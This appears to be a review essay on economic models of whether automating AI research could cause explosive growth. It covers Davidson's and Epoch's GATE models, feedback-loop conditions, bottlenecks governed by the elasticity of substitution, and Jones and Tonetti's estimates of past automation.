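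In 2023, Davidson thought AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, and his forecast put the median date for automating all of them at 2043. His model ignores shortages of training data and delays between developing and deploying AI. It also assumes that workers move immediately from automated tasks to the remaining ones, and that investment will rise once people recognize AI's potential, rather than deriving that rise from the profits firms expect.

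### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025), a simulation model from Epoch AI, calculates investment instead of assuming that it rises. An imaginary planner decides each year how much output to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and ordinary capital, to make people as well off as possible over time. More automation raises the return on AI, so the planner invests more, which leads to more automation.

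GATE takes the idea of a gap in effective compute from Davidson. Above a threshold, the automated share rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. With a 10,000-fold gap, each tenfold increase automates another quarter of the tasks that people did at the start. GATE also distinguishes the compute used to train an AI from the compute used to run it. Running a model for longer can partly make up for a smaller training run, with each tenfold reduction in training compute requiring 10 to 100 times more compute per use.

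GATE cites Charles Jones's 1995 model as the source of its equations for hardware and software progress. Its tasks, which are complementary and numbered from 0 to 1, resemble those of the 2017 paper, but GATE credits Davidson as the inspiration for its automation step. It also adds limits that Aghion and colleagues left out of their equations, including the rising cost of expanding chip production quickly and an optional factor in fixed supply, such as land.

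Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that growth surges more easily in GATE than expected and that the model supports much larger investments in AI. They contrasted this with Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI would add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years. The investment result depends heavily on the planner, who by default foresees how AI will develop and counts benefits that a private investor couldn't capture. GATE's results are therefore a better guide to how much investment would be worthwhile than to how much firms will invest. Optional settings can remove each of the planner's advantages.

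### A network of research sectors

Simulations with this many parameters make it hard to see which assumptions cause growth to accelerate. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek instead derived a general condition for explosive growth, which they define as a growth rate that keeps rising, not one that passes 30%. Korinek had earlier written the review of growth models with Trammell.

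Their model economy has a network of research sectors and two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive. Better chips, for example, let software researchers run more AI, and better software gets more work out of every chip. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

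A simplified example with two sectors, software and hardware, shows how the effects add up. Let AI labor be the amount of work that AI systems can do, which is proportional to software efficiency times hardware performance. Let r be the number of doublings of a technology that each doubling of cumulative research brings, and f the automated share of research in that sector. In the Cobb-Douglas case, with human effort and spending on chips held constant, growth explodes if

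r_S f_S + r_H f_H > 1

where S stands for software and H for hardware.

Suppose software research is fully automated but r_S is only 0.8. A 1% increase in AI labor then eventually improves software by 0.8%, so the software loop alone would fade out. If 5% of hardware research is also automated and r_H is 5, Davidson's 2023 estimate, the same 1% increase raises hardware research by 0.05% and hardware performance by 0.25%. The software and hardware improvements together raise AI labor by 1.05%, which is enough for an explosion.

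The economic loop adds a third term to the sum. If r_S were 0.72, the sum would be 0.97 without this term and growth would not explode. If AI also did 5% of the work of producing goods, a 1% increase in AI labor would raise output, and therefore spending on chips, by 0.05%. That would bring the sum to 1.02.

The same method applied to one technology and one stock of capital gives Aghion and colleagues' condition γ > 1. It also explains why automating research alone leads to a singularity in their model only if φ is above 0. With a single technology, r equals 1/(1−φ), which is above 1 exactly when φ is positive. In a network of sectors, growth can explode even if it would not do so in any sector alone.

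In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so the result isn't a forecast that a singularity will happen in six years.

The timing also depends on how far the feedback exceeds the threshold. With one fully automated sector, the singularity occurs after 1/[(r − 1)g] years, where g is the initial growth rate of cumulative research. If g is 100% a year, the singularity occurs after 4 years when r is 1.25 and after 20 years when r is 1.05. A small error in measuring the returns to research can therefore change the forecast from a rapid explosion to a slow one, or to none.

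Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, a non-mathematical essay based on then-unpublished work by Halperin and Houlden, gave rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology, and 80% for the production of more chips. The software loop, though the least certain, would act soonest, because better software gets more out of chips already in use, while better chip designs have no effect until factories produce them.

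### How fast automation must advance

The benchmark model of Davidson and colleagues has no bottlenecks, so more AI labor in 5% of tasks can keep raising output without limit. This is partly why small automated shares are effective in the model. When tasks are complements, the gain is limited. At σ = 2/3, automating 5% of tasks can never raise output by more than about 17%.

Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough. Aghion and colleagues' task model gives a rough idea of how fast that is if its formula for income shares is applied to research, with AI labor in place of capital. To keep human work from becoming a tighter bottleneck, the ratio of automated to human tasks must grow in proportion to AI labor per researcher raised to the power 1 − σ. The table starts from research that is half automated and shows the largest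 share of tasks that people could still be doing without the bottleneck tightening.

| Growth in AI labor per researcher | σ = 1/2 | σ = 2/3 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| 100-fold | 9% | 18% | 39% |
| 1,000-fold | 3% | 9% | 33% |

If AI labor grows tenfold every year, the automated share of research must rise from 50% to 91% within three years when σ = 2/3, but only to 67% when σ = 0.9.

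Once the tasks still done by people limit research, automating a constant fraction of them each year produces steady growth, as in the 2017 paper. Growth keeps accelerating only if that fraction keeps rising, and a singularity, in which AI labor becomes infinite at a finite date, requires the human share of tasks to reach zero by that date. If automation stops at 99% of tasks and σ = 2/3, research input can still rise to as much as a million times what people alone could supply, so physical limits or the supply of chips might well stop the acceleration before the last human tasks do.

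Whether automation can keep up depends on what AI progress consists of. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research with two kinds of improvement: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. Capability corresponds closely to β in the example above, and efficiency to AI labor, with computing power in place of capital. Efficiency works like population growth among automated researchers, but more of the same researchers may not be enough. The paper objects to its own benchmark model because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's leading researchers. If numbers can't replace ability, rapid gains in efficiency would run into bottlenecks unless capability also improved.

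Other 2026 papers, including *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite both Aghion and colleagues and the network model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that future research estimate from data whether acceleration would sustain itself once economic feedback is included, extend the paper's model to treat software, hardware and data as separate sectors, and model research taste, the ability to choose promising problems.

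## How tightly bottlenecks limit growth

The takeoff models can produce a short burst of growth or a long one, depending largely on how far output can rise before it is held back by the tasks AI does badly. Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the 2017 paper, reviewed Davidson's 2021 report and argued with him about this. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Jones called growth of 30% a year "very unlikely", mainly because of bottlenecks.

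He pointed to a farmer in Illinois who in 2018 harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine. Corn became cheap, and agriculture shrank from about half of US output to a couple of percent. Self-driving cars could likewise replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone to work sooner. Faster travel would require a new kind of vehicle, so the bottleneck would move from production to invention.

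Davidson replied that skilled cognitive work is scarce today, and that AI systems as good as the best doctors, lawyers and teachers could be copied without limit. He argued that output could grow a great deal before such services became too cheap to matter. Benjamin Jones saw no reason for such a delay, because prices fall as soon as quantities rise. He calculated that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income per person by only 50%, while Davidson calculated a fourfold rise.

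### The gain from infinitely productive tasks

Both answers follow from one formula. Let s be the share of spending that goes to the tasks in question. When σ is below 1 and the quantity of those tasks becomes infinite, their term in the production function vanishes. What remains is a fraction 1 − s of the original sum, and output is multiplied by

[1/(1−s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

When s is one half, Davidson's σ of 2/3 implies that output can rise at most fourfold. Benjamin Jones didn't state his value for σ, but a maximum gain of 50% implies about 0.37. Growing at 30% a year, the economy would reach that 50% limit in a year and a half.

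| Share of spending made infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +4% |
| One third | +11% | +19% | +50% | +125% |
| Half | +19% | +35% | +100% | +300% |
| 90% | +78% | +168% | +900% | +9,900% |

The formula holds everything else fixed, including the number of people who do the remaining tasks. The output ceiling in the 2017 model has a larger exponent because workers in that model can move to other tasks. If people did all the work at first and those in the automated half of tasks moved to the other half, both gains would double, to 3 times and 8 times the original output.

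Davidson thought AI could then direct robots in construction or work on whatever people still valued, such as longer lives, but Benjamin Jones expected displaced professionals and unionized government workers to resist. Davidson accepted that politics could cause long delays, but thought a region that allowed full automation would outgrow the rest. By the end, their views were closer than their first comments suggest, because Benjamin Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a sustained period of it.

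### Estimates of σ and of past automation

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to replace such guesses with US data. They warn in their March draft that the numbers may change, and the numbers have already changed since January. They assume a σ of 0.3. Gechert and colleagues surveyed published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor and argue for a mean of 0.3, while two more recent papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Charles Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper limits on σ because firms also automate more tasks when capital becomes cheaper, which makes capital and labor look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

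Their other evidence is that the share of US business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing has become vastly more abundant. The fall shows that σ is below 1 for computing, but it is consistent with both 0.3 and 2/3.

In their model, people and machines improve at each task at different rates, and a firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have.

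To measure automation, Charles Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines had taken them over. The automated share of tasks in private business as a whole rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. About 1.7% of the remaining tasks were automated each year, compared with 4.2% in the computer industry. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labor costs first. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines.

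These figures can be used to estimate how much faster machines have improved than people. Measured labor-augmenting productivity grew by 2.3% a year. Concentrating workers on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points, which leaves roughly −0.1 for people getting better at their tasks plus all other improvements. Total factor productivity (TFP), the output growth that more capital and labor don't explain, grew by 1.2% a year. The 1.3-point difference between −0.1 and 1.2 must come from better machines. Machines' share of income was 35%, so dividing by 0.35 implies that they improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people (the exact figure depends on rounding).

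Charles Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950 while machines and people kept improving at their actual rates. Machines would have become very good at a fixed set of tasks, their share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost. The loss is 57% if σ is 0.1 and more than 100% if σ is 0.5. Stopping automation in 1987 would have eliminated 20% of later TFP growth in the computer industry and at least half in carmaking, retail and software. These losses are probably overestimates, because researchers who could no longer automate new tasks would presumably have worked on something else.

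The automation rate is a larger problem. If ChatGPT overstated it by a factor of two, concentrating workers explains only 1.2 points of the 2.3, and the remaining 1.1 accounts for nearly all TFP growth. The gap between machines and people in private business then falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In software it becomes negative, though in computers it is still 2 points. An error of this size is quite possible. The instructions shown for motor vehicles covered only tasks that already existed in 1950, so they leave out work that people have taken up since. This suits a model with a fixed list of tasks, but if new human tasks matter, as Acemoglu and Restrepo argue, the method makes automation look faster than it was. In their January draft, Charles Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results.

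### How much cognitive automation could add

Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so making it infinitely productive would add about 2% to output at σ = 1/2, and less than 1% at σ = 0.3, the value Charles Jones and Tonetti use. They also consider cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP, which is half of all labor income. Making that work infinitely productive would add 18% to output by their figure, or 19% using the formula without rounding.

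That result depends on leaving the displaced workers idle. If they instead move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, labor in those tasks doubles. With the same σ and no extra capital, output then rises by about 48%. Retraining would take time, and many of the workers might be less productive in their new jobs, so with a fixed capital stock the true figure probably lies between these two results.

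Charles Jones repeats the argument for a wider audience in "A.I. and Our Economic Future", with an even smaller gain per task. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he calculates that replacing all cognitive labor, taken as 50% of economic inputs, would raise GDP by 19%, which matches a σ of 0.2. At Davidson's σ, the same change would quadruple output, so most of the difference between their estimates comes from a parameter that neither has measured for AI.

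US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived, and Charles Jones thinks AI may only be the next invention needed to keep that rate going. He also thinks growth could accelerate, but only if machines do the vast majority of tasks, so the benefits would arrive slowly. He warns that the dangers could come sooner, because an AI that excels only at software could help someone attack the financial system, where breaking one part may be enough to cause serious harm.

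### Two simulations of the future

Charles Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up the discovery of ideas, and new ideas make further automation worthwhile. They set φ at −2 and assume that people improve at their tasks by 0.5% a year. They chose the 0.5% figure by introspection, to fit the low values in their historical results.

If machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. For 75 years, the results are almost the same whether machines eventually do every task, all but 3% of them, or a share that approaches 100% without reaching it. After that, full automation brings explosive growth, but if some tasks permanently remain human, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

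In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. Charles Jones's slides from May 2026 show somewhat faster growth in both cases, reaching 13% by 2040 in this one.

The difference between the simulations comes from a measure of increasing returns, which they call Φ. It plays the same part as γ in the 2017 paper: above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. In the case where the human share of tasks fades gradually,

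Φ = [1/(1−φ)] × [e_L + e_K × capital share/labor share]

where e_L and e_K are the percentages by which people and machines become more productive when the stock of ideas grows by 1%. With e_L at 0.5, e_K at 4.13 and a capital share of about 36%, Φ is 0.95. Raising e_K to 9.96, the value for computers, gives 2.06. Even then, low substitutability delays the explosion by about 40 years.

A Φ of 0.95 is so close to 1 that small errors in it greatly change long-run growth. With population growing by 1% a year, it implies eventual growth of 19% a year, while 0.90 would imply 9%. Growth over the next few decades is less sensitive to Φ, because the economy approaches those rates slowly. But both simulations take the speed of machine improvement from the historical estimates, so if ChatGPT's automation rates are wrong, the simulated acceleration is wrong too.

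### Whether general AI breaks the pattern

The computer simulation partly answers people who think AI differs from earlier automation. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor considers the simulated growth too slow and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The essay argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when what a system learned on one task began to transfer to others. Charles Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. As evidence of a new trend, the essay cites the growing length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

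Those measurements are good evidence that the automation of cognitive work has sped up. They are much weaker evidence about the jobs that Charles Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades, such as looking after a confused patient at night or rewiring an old building. For these jobs, Bayesian Investor's argument depends on robots, which it predicts will match a typical person at general physical work around 2030. If they do, the model itself produces much faster growth, as the essay points out. So this part of the dispute is about when robots will become good enough, not about the economics.

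Bayesian Investor goes further and argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the bottleneck. That would be true only if machines could expand every remaining task cheaply, but Bayesian Investor also expects energy to limit growth after 2030. An energy shortage would hold back an automated economy in the same way that a shortage of nurses holds back the present one, and the size of the effect would still depend on σ.

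Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as a measure of past automation but doubts that its parameters will stay the same as AI advances. For example, φ could rise if AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work. In the equation for Φ, raising φ from −2 to −1 lifts Φ in the slower simulation from 0.95 to about 1.4. Any φ above roughly −1.86 is enough to cross the threshold, so even a small increase could matter. Coey supports the argument with anecdotes and doesn't estimate how much φ would change.

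Coey also objects that the model has only one stock of ideas, which improves machines and people in a fixed pattern. Real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are highest, and AI companies would use AI to improve AI. The network model of Davidson and colleagues does include AI that improves AI. But schools and hospitals have been expensive for decades without becoming much more efficient, which suggests that high rewards alone are not enough to ease bottlenecks. They might be enough if AI supplied enough capable researchers.

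Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers can grow through investment, as a third input beside capital and labor. This changes little by itself, because the existing model already allows capital to replace a person completely in any task. Digital workers would speed up growth if they could do the remaining tasks sooner than capital can in the model, so the argument again depends on the pace of automation.

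### Whether σ can change

A low σ estimated from past data is a weak guide to a world with a thousand times as much cognitive work. The formula assumes that σ stays constant however large the change, but most estimates come from fairly small shifts in prices and quantities. The true σ could be higher, because firms find more ways to replace a scarce input when they have years to reorganize. It could also be lower, because an input that is easy to do without now may become essential as everything around it grows. The computer evidence covers a change of the right size, and spending did fall, but people still decided what the computers should calculate.

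Redesigning work is one way to escape a bottleneck. Davidson suggested to Benjamin Jones that AI could do most of a doctor's or lawyer's work while a qualified person formally approved it, or that AI could coach less skilled workers on the job. Benjamin Jones answered that if the professional is still needed for part of the job, that part becomes the new bottleneck. How much it limits output depends on how long that part takes. A doctor who needs an hour to check each diagnosis limits output far more than one who needs a minute.

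Charles Jones and Tonetti include redesign in their model, in the form of new procedures for old tasks such as tilling the soil. Redesign therefore happens at its historical pace in their forecast, and AI would have to speed it up to change the result.

Coey's final objection is that people and AI often do a task together instead of one replacing the other. If so, better AI makes people more productive at the tasks that limit output. In the simulation with permanent human tasks, long-run growth equals the rate at which people improve, so raising that rate from 0.5% to 2% would raise long-run growth by the same amount. This is perhaps the most useful of the criticisms, since it means growth could speed up even if no more tasks were automated. Coey concedes, though, that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

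### Bottlenecks within research

If AI could do research without people, it might remove the other bottlenecks one by one. Benjamin Jones doubted this in his exchange with Davidson because research needs new facts as well as new theories. Many theories fit any set of observations, so an AI that needed a larger particle collider to choose between its theories would have to wait for someone to build one.

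Benjamin Jones returned to the subject in a 2025 paper on AI in research and development. According to Charles Jones and Tonetti, the paper measures the importance of research tasks by their share of costs and suggests that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates research. Under the formula for infinitely productive tasks, if AI made tasks that account for half of research spending infinitely productive, the effective amount of research would double at σ = 1/2. With φ = −2, technology would eventually be about 26% more advanced than otherwise. At σ = 0.3, it would be about 10% more advanced.

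Both figures assume that the automated part of research stops growing, and experiments may become faster or cheaper. A software experiment needs computing power and perhaps takes hours or days, while a clinical trial needs patients and often takes years. Rapid progress in AI research is therefore weak evidence that medicine will progress as quickly.

### Evidence from late 2026

In November 2026 METR analyzed OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The bottlenecks in this branch of AI research have evidently not been tight enough to prevent an acceleration. But the loss figures alone don't show how much of it came from automated researchers rather than better human ideas or larger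 training runs, and they contain no information about σ in the rest of the economy.

US productivity has not accelerated in the same way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports 2.1% annual growth since late 2019, far below the 4.2% at which the computer simulation begins, so the whole economy is not yet automating like the computer industry. Bottlenecks may not be the reason, because most of the period came before AI could complete long tasks, and companies take time to adopt new tools.

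Near-term forecasts also differ widely. Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over a decade, while Aghion and Bunel, using different empirical assumptions, calculated 0.7. A few more years of data could show which forecast is closer, but would be less useful for testing the slower of Charles Jones and Tonetti's simulations, in which growth rises by only half a percentage point in about fifty years.
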